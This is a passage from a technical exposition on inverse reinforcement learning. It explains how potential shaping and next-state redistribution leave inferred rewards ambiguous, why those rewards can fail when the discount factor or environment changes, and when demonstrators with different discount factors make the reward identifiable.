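### Optimal behaviour fixes much less

A demonstrator that always acts optimally shows which actions are best but not by how much. Suppose the detour example had a third route, with an immediate reward of 5. At γ = 0.9, an optimal demonstrator always takes the detour, which is worth 9. It would do the same whether the immediate rewards for the other two routes were 8 and 5, 5 and 8, or −1,000 and 8.9. If the detour later closes, a machine with the inferred reward may therefore choose the worse remaining route.

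*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem of Ng and colleagues to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To construct such a change, pick any function ψ of the state to serve as the new optimal value function. Give every optimal action an expected reward for which

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] = ψ(s)

and give every other action any expected reward that makes the left-hand side smaller. There is no limit on how much smaller. Except in the tiny case of one state and two actions, every environment has pairs of rewards that share all their optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

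If the demonstrator always breaks ties the same way, even the optimal policies are uncertain. An action it never takes could be as good as the one it does take, or far worse, so the all-zero reward still fits. To exclude that reward, the algorithm must assume that the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time. Any action the demonstrator never takes must then be worse.

### Shaping in a new environment

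The argument about icy roads was that a reward also works in a new environment, and this remains true after potential shaping. The telescoping proof applies to each run separately and doesn't use the run's probability, so it still holds when the transition function changes.

Skalse and Abate give an exact version of this result. Two rewards give the same ranking, by expected return, of all probability distributions over runs (trajectories) from a given starting state if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. These distributions include ones that no policy could produce.

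The proof borrows from utility theory. Among all runs from the starting state, some run has the highest return under the first reward and some run has the lowest. Any other run falls somewhere in between, so it is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best run with some probability p and the worst run otherwise. The second reward ranks all distributions in the same way, so under that reward too the run must be as good as the lottery. This forces the two returns to be related by

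G₂ = aG₁ + b

for every run, with a greater than zero (unless all runs are equally good, in which case a can simply be 1). Multiplying returns by a is the same as multiplying rewards by a. Adding b to every return from the starting state is the same as potential shaping, by the converse result above.

Any policy in any environment produces a distribution over runs, so a reward that is correct up to shaping and scaling ranks policies correctly under any transition function, as long as γ stays the same. This is the strongest form of the claim that rewards transfer.

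Ordering policies the same way under every transition function is a slightly weaker condition than ranking all distributions the same way. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if that action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if it moves the agent elsewhere, and the other swaps the two amounts. Shaping and scaling can't turn one function into the other, but in any given environment both rank policies the same way, by how often they take that action, with later occasions discounted.

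### Why next-state redistribution does not transfer

Next-state redistribution preserves an action's *expected* reward, which depends on the transition function. Suppose that braking late on a dry road causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and the true reward for a crash is −1,000. The expected reward for braking late is then −1. A reward of −1 for braking late, whether or not the car crashes, explains the same driving perfectly. If the chance of a crash on ice is 1 in 10, the true expected reward falls to −100, while the inferred one stays at −1. The inferred reward is therefore badly wrong when the transition function changes, which is the kind of situation where learning a reward was supposed to be an advantage.

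Skalse and Abate describe a case where the preference reverses completely. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for any rightward move, including diagonal ones, −1 for any leftward move and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, trying to go right has an expected reward of 1 under both. On a grid where the agent always moves where it intends, it should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

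Any change in the transition function, even a small one in a single state, provably gives different optimal policies to some pair of rewards that the demonstrator's behaviour could not separate. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every inferred reward fails on a slightly different road.

The problem remains even if a designer considers only rewards that depend on the state and action. Redistribution can't then occur by itself, but shaping has to use an average over next states. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of reaching a state with a potential of 10, and other potentials are zero. At γ = 0.9, shaping adds 4.5 to that action's reward. If the action always reaches that state in the new environment, the correct addition would be 9. The reward function still includes the old 4.5, so the shaping no longer cancels.

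### Where the proof uses the discount factor

Potential shaping on individual steps does not depend on the transition function, but it does depend on γ. The sum telescopes because γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) at step t cancels −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) at step t + 1. In the positive term, one factor of γ comes from the shaping formula and the other t come from the agent's discounting, while all t + 1 factors in the negative term come from the agent's discounting.

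The two terms therefore cancel only if the shaping formula and the agent use the same γ. In an inferred reward, the shaping formula contains the learning discount factor γ1. If an agent optimises that reward at γ2, the positive term has one factor of γ1 where the negative term has γ2, so part of the potential remains in the return at every step.

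## Why the guarantee fails when the discount factor changes

Skalse and Abate prove that changing the discount factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The guarantee fails because part of the potential no longer cancels. This happens even if the behavioural model is right, the data are unlimited, the algorithm used the demonstrator's own discount factor, and the system will work in the same environment as the demonstrator.

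### What shaping leaves behind

The shaping term in an inferred reward is γ1Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Adding and subtracting γ2Φ(s′) splits it into two parts:

γ1Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ2Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′)

The bracket is ordinary potential shaping for an agent with discount factor γ2. It lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change any decision. The remainder, (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′), is an extra reward for entering the state s′, and nothing cancels it. Over a whole run, it adds

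(γ1 − γ2) [ Φ(s₁) + γ2Φ(s₂) + γ2²Φ(s₃) + … ]

to the return, and this sum depends on which states the agent visits. An agent that optimises the inferred reward at γ2 therefore behaves as if somebody had taken the true reward and attached a bonus or a penalty to each state. If γ2 is lower than γ1, states with a positive potential carry a bonus and states with a negative one carry a penalty. If γ2 is higher, it's the other way round.

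The bonus is the product of the change in the discount factor and the potential. A designer can keep the change small, but the demonstrator's behaviour at γ1 does not limit the size of the potential. At γ1, a potential of any size shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it does not affect the action frequencies.

### The detour example at 0.85

Suppose the demonstrator in the detour example has a discount factor of 0.9. Assume also that the inferred reward differs from the true reward by a shaping term whose potential is −20 at s1 and zero at s0 and s2.

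| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) = −18 | −18 |
| s1 to s2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −18 + 0.9 × 30 = 9 under the inferred reward, the same as under the true reward. The direct route is worth 8 under both. A system that optimises the inferred reward at 0.9 therefore takes the detour, like the demonstrator.

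When the discount factor drops to 0.85, the detour is worth 8.5 under the true reward, so it is still better than the direct route. Under the inferred reward, the detour is worth −18 + 0.85 × 30 = 7.5, so the system takes the direct route and loses 0.5 of true reward. The remainder, (0.9 − 0.85) × (−20) = −1, explains the whole difference between 8.5 and 7.5.

A system with the true reward would also eventually give up the detour, at a discount factor of 0.8. A system with the inferred reward gives it up at about 0.867, so it makes the wrong choice at every discount factor between the two.

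The same problem appears without any mention of potentials. The demonstrator's choices at 0.9 reveal how much better the detour is than the direct route. If we take the direct route's reward of 8 as given, the two rewards along the detour must satisfy

first reward + 0.9 × second reward = 9

One equation can't determine both rewards. For example, 0 and 10 are a solution, and so are −18 and 30. To choose correctly with a discount factor of 0.85, the system needs to know the first reward plus 0.85 times the second, and this sum is different for each solution. The table lists a few solutions.

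| Φ(s1) | Rewards along the detour | Value at 0.9 | When the detour is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −180, then 210 | 9 | γ above 0.895 |
| −20 | −18, then 30 | 9 | γ above 0.867 |
| 0 (true reward) | 0, then 10 | 9 | γ above 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.5, then 5 | 9 | γ above 0.7 |
| 10 | 9, then 0 | 9 | always |
| 30 | 27, then −20 | 9 | γ below 0.95 |

All six rewards explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. With a potential of 5, the system still takes the detour at a discount factor of 0.75, when it should have switched to the direct route. With a potential of 30, the detour gives a positive reward first and a negative one later, so a system with a high enough discount factor avoids it. At 0.96, that system takes the direct route, worth 8, when the detour is actually worth 9.6.

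Skalse and Abate explain their result with the same three states and an arbitrary number X as the potential of s1. Whatever the original rewards are, a sufficiently large positive or negative X reverses the choice at s0. At a discount factor of 0.85, any potential below −10 is enough. At 0.899, a change of only 0.001, the potential has to be below −990.

Watching the demonstrator in s1 doesn't help tell the original reward from the shaped one either. Suppose a second action also led from s1 to s2, with a reward of 4 instead of 10. A noisy demonstrator's choices would reveal that the first action's reward is 6 higher, but shaping turns 10 and 4 into 30 and 24, which keeps the same difference.

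The errors also affect predictions about the demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the detour 73% of the time at a discount factor of 0.9. If its discount factor fell to 0.85, it would take the detour about 62% of the time, but the inferred reward function with rewards of −18 and 30 predicts 38%.

### What an impatient demonstrator doesn't reveal

In the extreme case, the demonstrator has a discount factor of zero and considers only the next reward. An example is a diner who always orders the best dish in whichever restaurant they are in. Their orders show which dishes they prefer on each menu, but not which restaurant is better, which somebody planning a week of dinners for them would need to know.

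Setting γ1 to zero in the shaping formula leaves only −Φ(s), which subtracts the same number from every reward in a state. That number can differ between restaurants without changing the diner's choices.

A more patient demonstrator reveals something about which states are better, because it chooses where to go partly based on later rewards. But each choice depends on the immediate reward plus γ1 times the value of what follows, and the demonstrator's behaviour never reveals the reward and the value separately. An agent with a different discount factor has to weight them differently.

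### A wrong choice that patience doesn't explain

In the detour example, the best route depends on the discount factor under both the true reward and the inferred one. The inferred reward can cause worse errors than switching routes at the wrong discount factor.

Suppose an agent can be in either of two rooms, A and B, and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in A and 0 for each step that ends in B. The agent should always choose A, whatever its discount factor.

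Let γ1 be 0.9, and let the potential be −20 in A and zero in B. The inferred rewards are then:

| Step | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 20 |
| B to A | 1 | −17 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 |

From A, the agent can collect a reward of 20 by leaving or 3 per step by staying. Staying forever is worth 30 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent stays, but only 15 at 0.8, so it leaves. From B, moving to A and staying there is worth 10 at 0.9 but −5 at 0.8, so the agent never goes back at 0.8.

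Calculating the remainder gives the same answer more quickly. At a discount factor of 0.8, the remainder is (0.9 − 0.8) × (−20) = −2 for every step that ends in A. This outweighs the true reward of 1, so the agent always chooses B. It earns no true reward, the worst result any policy can get, when it could have earned 1 per step, for a discounted total of 5.

The true best policy is the same at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, so a designer who knew the true reward would have no reason to expect behaviour to change. The change comes entirely from the inference. The remainder also applies at every step here, whereas in the detour example it applies only once, because the agent enters s1 at most once.

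### The general result

Skalse and Abate state the result as Theorem 54 of their 2024 paper. It has three conditions:

- The behavioural model predicts the same behaviour for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with γ1.
- γ2 is different from γ1.
- The transition function is *non-trivial*, which means that in at least one state, two actions give different probabilities for the next state.

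Under these conditions, there are always two rewards that are indistinguishable under the model at γ1 but have different optimal policies at γ2. Since a reward's optimal policies come at the top of its policy ordering, the two rewards also order policies differently at γ2.

The last condition is very mild, because it requires only one state where the agent's action affects the next state. The theorem still needs it, because the discount factor doesn't change the best policy when no action affects the next state.

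The first of the proof's three steps is to find a state that the agent can choose to visit more or less often. Skalse and Abate call a state *controllable* if two policies have different expected numbers of visits to it, with later visits discounted. To show that a non-trivial transition function always has such a state, suppose there were none. Any reward that depended only on the current state would then give every policy the same values. Those values are (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where r is the reward and only P, the table of transition probabilities, depends on the policy. If the values are the same for every policy, whatever r is, then (I − γP)⁻¹ must be the same for every policy, and so must P. But that is possible only if the agent's actions never affect the next state, which would make the transition function trivial.

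Next, we shape the reward that is zero everywhere at γ1, using a potential that is any nonzero number X at the controllable state and zero at all the others. By the theorem's first condition, the model predicts the same behaviour for both the shaped reward and the zero reward.

Finally, work out the value of a policy π under the shaped reward at γ2. It is

J(π) = (γ1 − γ2) X n(π) − pX

where n(π) is the discounted number of times that π is expected to enter the controllable state, and p is the probability of starting there. This is just the remainder identity, averaged over runs. Because the state is controllable, n(π) is not the same for all policies, so some policies are better than others. Under the zero reward, all policies are equally good and therefore all optimal. The two rewards have different optimal policies at γ2, as the theorem requires.

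The proof uses a very unusual case, a demonstrator with zero reward and therefore no preferences, but Skalse and Abate also prove a lemma that applies to any true reward R. For each R, there is another reward R† that ranks some policies above others at γ2, and adding any multiple of R† to R leaves the demonstrator's predicted behaviour at γ1 unchanged.

The guarantee therefore fails for every true reward R. Any policy that is optimal for R plus a very large positive multiple of R† must be close to the best policy for R†, and any policy that is optimal for R plus a very large negative multiple must be close to the worst. No policy can be close to both, so at least one of these sums has different optimal policies from R, even though both are consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour.

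Skalse and Abate use the same lemma to show that, however close γ1 and γ2 are, such rewards can be almost as far apart as possible in STARC distance, which measures how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They also use Theorem 54 to derive a similar result for an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor for the demonstrator.

The theorem shows that some rewards that fit the behaviour are misleading, but not how likely an algorithm is to return one. In the detour example, every potential above −10 still leads to the right choice at a discount factor of 0.85. An algorithm might have a convention that reliably picks one of these potentials, but that convention would have to rely on something other than the demonstrator's behaviour at 0.9.

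### Which demonstrators the theorem covers

All three standard behavioural models meet the theorem's condition on shaping, so the theorem applies to every algorithm that uses one of them.

The theorem also covers many models that nobody has proposed yet. Shaping does not change an action's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so the theorem applies to any model that predicts behaviour from advantages alone. In one such model, the demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Skalse and Abate argue that a behavioural model with ordinary exponential discounting will naturally be unaffected by shaping. A more realistic model of people's mistakes may therefore not help with this problem.

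The theorem applies unless a demonstrator's behaviour depends on rewards in some way that their discounted total doesn't capture. For instance, someone who refused to take any step with a reward below −10 might take the detour if its rewards were 0 and 10 but not if they were −18 and 30. Their behaviour would then differ between two reward functions that all three standard models treat as equivalent.

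An inferred reward can fail at γ2 even without shaping if the demonstrator is optimal. At a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator takes the detour whether the reward for the direct route is 2, 8 or 8.9. If the system infers 8.9, it switches to the direct route when the discount factor falls to 0.89, but if it infers 2, it doesn't switch until 0.2.

### Scaling and redistribution remain harmless

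The rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator's behaviour can also differ by next-state redistribution and, if the algorithm doesn't know how noisy the demonstrator is, by a positive multiplier. Neither difference affects which policies are optimal when only the discount factor changes.

Scaling preserves the ranking of policies at any discount factor. Redistribution doesn't change any action's expected reward, and the Bellman equation uses only expected rewards, so the Q-values stay the same whatever γ is. Shaping can become harmful when γ changes, because its definition includes γ. Its definition doesn't include the transition function, so shaping stays harmless when only the transition function changes, but redistribution can become harmful then because its definition does include that function.

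| Difference between two rewards | If only γ changes | If only the transition function changes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Harmless | Harmless |
| Next-state redistribution | Harmless | Can reverse choices |
| Potential shaping | Can reverse choices | Harmless |

Shaping can therefore make a reward learned from a short-sighted driver fail in a far-sighted machine on the same road. The failure on ice had a different cause, redistribution.

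If the demonstrator is noisy and follows the assumed model, the inferred reward ranks policies at γ2 exactly as the true reward plus (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′) would, for some unknown potential Φ. Nothing else that the behaviour leaves undetermined affects this ranking. In the earlier count for ten states and two actions, the 180 degrees of freedom from redistribution remain harmless, and only the ten from shaping can cause errors.

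### Potentials that are harmless at every discount factor

Some potentials cause no errors at any discount factor. The remainder affects choices only if its total differs between policies. If, from any given starting state, the expected potential at each future step is the same under all policies, the remainder adds the same amount to every policy's value and the ranking doesn't change.

The converse also holds. If a potential is harmless at every discount factor and for every possible true reward, its expected value at each step must be the same under every policy. To see why, consider two policies whose total remainders differ at some γ2. If the true reward is minus half the remainder, adding the remainder leaves plus half the remainder, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies with different totals. A harmless potential must therefore give all policies the same total at every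 γ2. Apart from the factor γ1 − γ2, this total is a power series in γ2 whose coefficients are the expected potentials at successive steps, so if the totals are equal at every γ2, the coefficients must be equal too.

A potential can also be harmless by luck. Two routes might have the same total remainder at a discount factor of 0.85 but not at 0.8. Or the remainder might favor the choice that is already best under the true reward. In the example with two rooms, at 0.8, a potential of 5 in A adds 0.5 to the reward for choosing A, which the agent should choose anyway. With a different true reward, the same potential could cause an error.

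In the detour example, the condition holds when s1 and s2 have the same potential. The agent is always in s1 or s2 after the start, so the potential stays the same from then on. The potential of s0 makes no difference, because the agent never returns there. In larger problems, a potential could depend on something the agent can't influence. For example, if a delivery robot's potential depends only on the weather, its route doesn't affect the potential at any future step. If the transition function is trivial, every potential satisfies the condition, which is why Theorem 54 has to exclude that case.

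The simplest harmless potential is the same number in every state. In a task that never ends, it adds the same constant to every reward, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount at any γ2. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) therefore counts a constant shift as potential shaping at every discount factor.

In the ten-state example, one of the ten degrees of freedom from shaping is therefore always harmless, and up to nine may cause errors.

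### Tasks that end

When the discount factor changes, a constant potential is no longer harmless if the task can end and the designer has set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The potential is then not really constant, because it falls to zero when the episode ends. Setting terminal potentials to zero does keep shaping harmless in such tasks as long as the discount factor stays the same.

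At the original discount factor, adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the ranking of episodes that reach a terminal state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that it lowers the discounted total of each such episode by exactly c, regardless of its length.

At a different discount factor, the length of the episode matters. If the potential is c in every non-terminal state, the remainder is (γ1 − γ2)c for each step that doesn't end the episode and zero for the last step. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if (γ1 − γ2)c is positive, and by ending it sooner if it is negative.

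Suppose the detour example ends when the agent reaches s2, and let the potential be −20 in s0 and s1. With γ1 = 0.9, the inferred reward is 28 for the direct route, while the detour gives rewards of 2 and then 30. At 0.9, the detour is worth 29, so it is better by 1, which is the correct difference. At 0.85, it is worth only 27.5, so the agent takes the direct route. This happens because the detour's extra step now carries a penalty of 1. At 0.95, that step would carry a bonus of 1 instead.

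Khabibullaev and Dandekar provide a more realistic case in their work on navigation. Their agents learn to reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid by passing through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava, and can see only a small area around them. In one condition, the potential is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, divided by its length at the start. It rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, they split the shaping term into

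γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

This is the remainder identity with γ1 = γ and γ2 = 1. The bracketed term is a reward for progress towards the goal. The remainder is 0.01 times the fraction of the distance still to go, so the agent gets a small reward at every step, even if it only turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. This reward is larger the farther the agent is from the goal.

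Without discounting (γ2 = 1), these per-step rewards add up. An agent that stays at the starting distance until the time limit of 324 steps collects 3.24. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects only about 0.1 from the per-step rewards, plus 1 for progress and about 0.94 for completing the task, for a total of roughly 2.05. Waiting therefore earns more than reaching the goal. At γ2 = 0.99, waiting earns about 0.96 and reaching the goal about 1.78, so the ranking is correct. Although the potential never exceeds 1 in absolute value and the discount factor changes by only 0.01, the episodes are long enough for the remainder to outweigh the task reward.

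Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not directly test a change in the discount factor. They designed the potential themselves instead of inferring a reward, and they trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. Some agents with a 5 × 5 view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. To check whether the reward for standing still was responsible, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned that reward into a small penalty. Some agents still got stuck, so the reward for standing still can't alone explain the loops.

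## Recovering the reward from demonstrators with different discount factors

A demonstrator with discount factor γ1 behaves the same whether or not its reward contains a shaping term built with γ1. A demonstrator with another discount factor would generally behave differently if that term were added. So an algorithm that observes both, and knows that they pursue the same reward, can rule out many rewards that are consistent with the behavior of only one. This is one form of the third position, that richer data restore the guarantee.

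The first demonstrator has learning discount factor γ1 and the second has γ1′. The results below assume that the algorithm is given both, which is easier than the case of several demonstrators with unknown discount factors.

### Every reward that fits one demonstrator

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that explain the policy π of a soft-optimal demonstrator:

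R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ1 E[ v(s′) ]

Here α is the weight on entropy, and v can be any function of the state. For each v, exactly one reward fits the demonstrator's behavior, and v is the demonstrator's value function under that reward, including the entropy bonus. The reward in the formula depends on the state and action but not on the next state. This restriction doesn't matter when only the discount factor changes, because rewards affect the choice of action only through their expected values.

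A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses each action with log-probability (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α. Replacing Q with R + γ1 E[V(s′)] and solving for R gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that fits must have this form. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that any v gives a reward that fits. For a given v, let g(s) be the amount by which the optimal value under the resulting reward exceeds v(s). Their argument implies that the largest g is at most γ1 times itself, so it can't be positive, and that the smallest is at least γ1 times itself, so it can't be negative. Hence g is zero everywhere and v is the value function.

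The freedom to choose v(s) in each state is the same ambiguity that potential shaping creates, because replacing the true value function V with v is equivalent to shaping the reward with the potential V − v.

In the detour example, with α = 1 and γ1 = 0.9, the true values are about 9.31 at s0, 10 at s1 and 0 at s2. From these, the formula gives the true rewards of 0 and 10 along the detour. Changing only v(s1), from 10 to 30, gives −18 and 30, the rewards that led to the wrong choice at a discount factor of 0.85.

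An algorithm has to use some v, even if its designer never thinks about the choice. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming the demonstrator cares only about the next reward.

### Adding a second demonstrator

Suppose a second demonstrator in the detour example has a discount factor of 0.5. The detour is worth 5 to this demonstrator and the direct route is worth 8, so at α = 1 it takes the detour about 5% of the time. Under the reward with −18 and 30, the detour would be worth −3 and the demonstrator would take it about once in 60,000 decisions, so a modest number of observations is enough to reject that reward.

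The two demonstrators together do more than reject particular candidates. Let x be the first reward on the detour minus the reward for the direct route. Let y be the reward for leaving s1 minus the reward for staying in s2 for one step. Both routes end in s2, but the detour arrives one step later, so the detour's advantage over the direct route is x + γy. The first demonstrator's choices, 73% to 27%, correspond to an advantage of 1, and the second's correspond to −3:

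x + 0.9y = 1

x + 0.5y = −3

Subtracting gives 0.4y = 4, so y = 10 and x = −8, which are the true differences. The detour's advantage at any other discount factor γ is 10γ − 8. With one demonstrator, the algorithm had only one point on this line.

In general, one formula for the reward must agree with the other. If π′ is the second demonstrator's policy and v′ its value function, then

α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ1 E[ v(s′) ] = α log π′(a | s) + v′(s) − γ1′ E[ v′(s′) ]

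for every state and action. The policies are known, so these are linear equations in the unknown values v and v′. With ten states and five actions there are 50 equations and 20 unknowns.

More equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, since some equations may repeat what others already imply. Cao and colleagues therefore look at how two solutions can differ. If w and w′ are the differences in v and v′, the policies drop out and

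w(s) − γ1 E[ w(s′) ] = w′(s) − γ1′ E[ w′(s′) ]

for every state and action. Some solutions always exist: w can be any constant c, with w′ equal to c(1 − γ1)/(1 − γ1′). These correspond to adding a constant to every reward, which no amount of behaviour can reveal. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems *value-distinguishing* if every solution has at least one of w and w′ constant. Their theorem states that for such a pair, either no reward explains both demonstrators, or the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

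If the demonstrators don't share a reward, 50 equations in 20 unknowns will usually have no solution, and the designer learns that an assumption was wrong. A single demonstrator can't provide this check, because the formula produces a reward for any policy that gives every action some probability.

The theorem also covers demonstrators in different environments, with a different transition function on each side of the equations.

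Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They first inferred a reward from one demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.95, starting the search from six random points. Each time, the policy matched the demonstrator's action probabilities to within a few ten-thousandths, but the inferred reward was wrong. When they added a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, every run recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. The fit to the demonstrators' behaviour was slightly worse, so a close fit is no evidence that the reward is right.

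### A condition that can be checked

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly because it involves all possible functions w and w′. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test based on the *rank* of a matrix, the number of linearly independent rows it has.

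Let P_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the agent takes action a, and let P_a′ be the same matrix in the second demonstrator's environment. Placing I − γ1P_a and I − γ1′P_a′ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all actions, gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is one less than the number of columns because the constant remains undetermined. With three or more demonstrators, the same kind of test applies to a larger matrix.

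The condition becomes simpler if both demonstrators act in the same environment. Suppose two rewards fit both of them. Their difference must be potential shaping at γ1, with some potential Φ, and also potential shaping at γ1′, with some potential Φ′. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

E[ W(s′) ] = Φ(s) − Φ′(s), where W = γ1Φ − γ1′Φ′

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of W at the next step must be the same whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then W is constant, Φ − Φ′ is constant, and so Φ is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant.

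For W to have this property, it must have the same expected values under P_a and P_b for every pair of actions a and b. Rolland and colleagues therefore subtract each of the other actions' tables from the first action's table and stack the results. Two demonstrators with different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1.

The discount factors do not appear in this condition, so in principle 0.90 and 0.89 work as well as 0.95 and 0.25 if the policies are known exactly. Rolland and colleagues also note that the same condition determines whether one demonstrator is enough when the reward depends only on the state.

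Cao and colleagues consider a class of problems in which two different discount factors are always enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as long as the action shifts the average next state. The state is a single number, such as a position, and the next state depends linearly on the current state and the action, plus random noise. The reward is quadratic, like a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. The value function is then also quadratic, with only two unknown coefficients apart from the constant, and behavior under a second discount factor determines both.

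### The detour example fails the test

The detour example has only one real choice, at s0. In s1 and s2 every action has the same result. The table for the direct route minus the table for the detour is

| From | To s0 | To s1 | To s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its rank is 1, but with three states the condition requires rank 2. So the two demonstrators don't determine the reward up to a constant, even though they were enough to work out the detour's advantage at every discount factor.

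There are four rewards to recover: one for each of the two routes out of s0, one for leaving s1 and one for staying in s2. The demonstrators reveal only two differences, x = −8 between the rewards at s0 and y = 10 between those at s1 and s2. Adding the same constant to all four rewards preserves both differences, which is the usual ambiguity in inferred rewards. The only other ambiguity is that a constant can be added to just the two rewards at s0.

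For instance, the direct route could give 108, and the detour could give 100 and then 10. The agent never returns to s0, so both routes gain 100 at any discount factor, and no decision changes. Cao and colleagues use the same observation in a related proof. If the agent leaves a state at once and can't return, nobody can learn the overall level of the rewards there.

Transfer to a new discount factor therefore does not require full identification. In the detour example, a designer who ran the rank test would conclude that the data were inadequate, even though any reward that fits both demonstrators leads to the right choice at every γ2.

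### Variables the agent can't influence

The same thing happens in many realistic problems. Weather, customer demand and stock market movements all affect what an agent should do, but the agent may have no effect on them. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value. They prove that if a problem contains such a variable, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant, even if the demonstrators have different discount factors or the variable evolves differently in their environments.

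This is because one can add a constant to every reward the agent receives while the variable has a particular value. For instance, an extra 5 on every rainy step would benefit all of a delivery robot's routes equally, so its behaviour wouldn't reveal the bonus. If the variable has several possible values, each has its own constant.

This negative result has limited consequences for transfer, because a potential that depends only on an exogenous variable, such as the weather in the delivery robot's case, is harmless at every discount factor. It would matter only if the machine, unlike the demonstrators, could influence the variable, as a large fund can move a price that a small investor cannot.

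### When two discount factors are not enough

Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for transfer, which is more relevant here. They ask when every reward that fits two demonstrators leads to soft-optimal behaviour, with the same weight on entropy, in a third decision problem with its own transition function and discount factor. This happens if and only if a third demonstrator, acting in the new problem, would reveal nothing further about the reward. In terms of the matrices, including the third demonstrator must raise the rank by exactly |S|, just enough to account for the |S| new unknown values. If it raises the rank by more, at least one reward fits the first two demonstrators but fails in the new problem.

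Demonstrators with two different discount factors may not be enough to recover the reward, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose two three-step routes have rewards of 0, 30, 0 and 8, 0, 25. They are equally good at γ = 0.4 and at γ = 0.8, so soft-optimal demonstrators with those discount factors would both choose each route half the time. They would behave the same way if the rewards of the two routes were swapped. But at γ = 0.6 the first route is better under the true rewards, with a discounted return of 18 compared to 17, while the swapped rewards make the second route better. The swapped rewards also lead to the wrong choice at γ = 0.9.

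The difference in discounted reward between two three-step routes has the form x + γy + γ²z, where x, y and z are the differences in reward at each step. Two discount factors give only two equations for these three unknowns, so a third is needed to solve for them. A single choice between two fixed routes of n steps requires n discount factors. The detour example needed only two because its routes differ for only two steps.

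The function W shows what goes wrong in general. Let W̄(s) be the expected value of W one step after state s, which by assumption doesn't depend on the action. Solving the earlier equations for the potential gives Φ = (W − γ1′W̄)/(γ1 − γ1′). Putting this into the remainder, (γ1 − γ2)Φ(s′), and summing over a run shows that the surviving ambiguity acts as a bonus for entering each state s′, equal to

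(γ1 − γ2)(γ2 − γ1′) / (γ1 − γ1′) × W̄(s′)

apart from an amount that is the same for every policy. The bonus disappears when γ2 equals either learning discount factor, as it must. Elsewhere it can be as large as one likes, because nothing in the data limits W̄. It is harmless only if the agent can't influence W̄ either, at the next step or later.

The agent does have such an influence in an example by Rolland and colleagues with three states and two actions. The chance of being in the third state at the next step is 30%, 20% or 50%, depending on the present state but not on the action. But the action affects whether the agent goes to the first state or the second, and these have different chances of leading to the third, so the agent can influence its chance of being in the third state two steps ahead. Demonstrators with two different discount factors leave enough ambiguity in this example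 for an inferred reward to fail at any third discount factor.

Rolland and colleagues prove that this can't happen if some action a₀ *commutes* with all the others, meaning that the probability of ending up in each state is the same whether the agent takes a₀ before or after the other action. The expected value of W two steps ahead then doesn't depend on which of the two actions comes first, and the same argument applies to every later step. The detour example meets this condition because the agent is in s2 after two steps in either order.

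### Experiments with exact policies

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed the stricter test. The rank was always 35, which is the 2 × 18 − 1 required for full identification.

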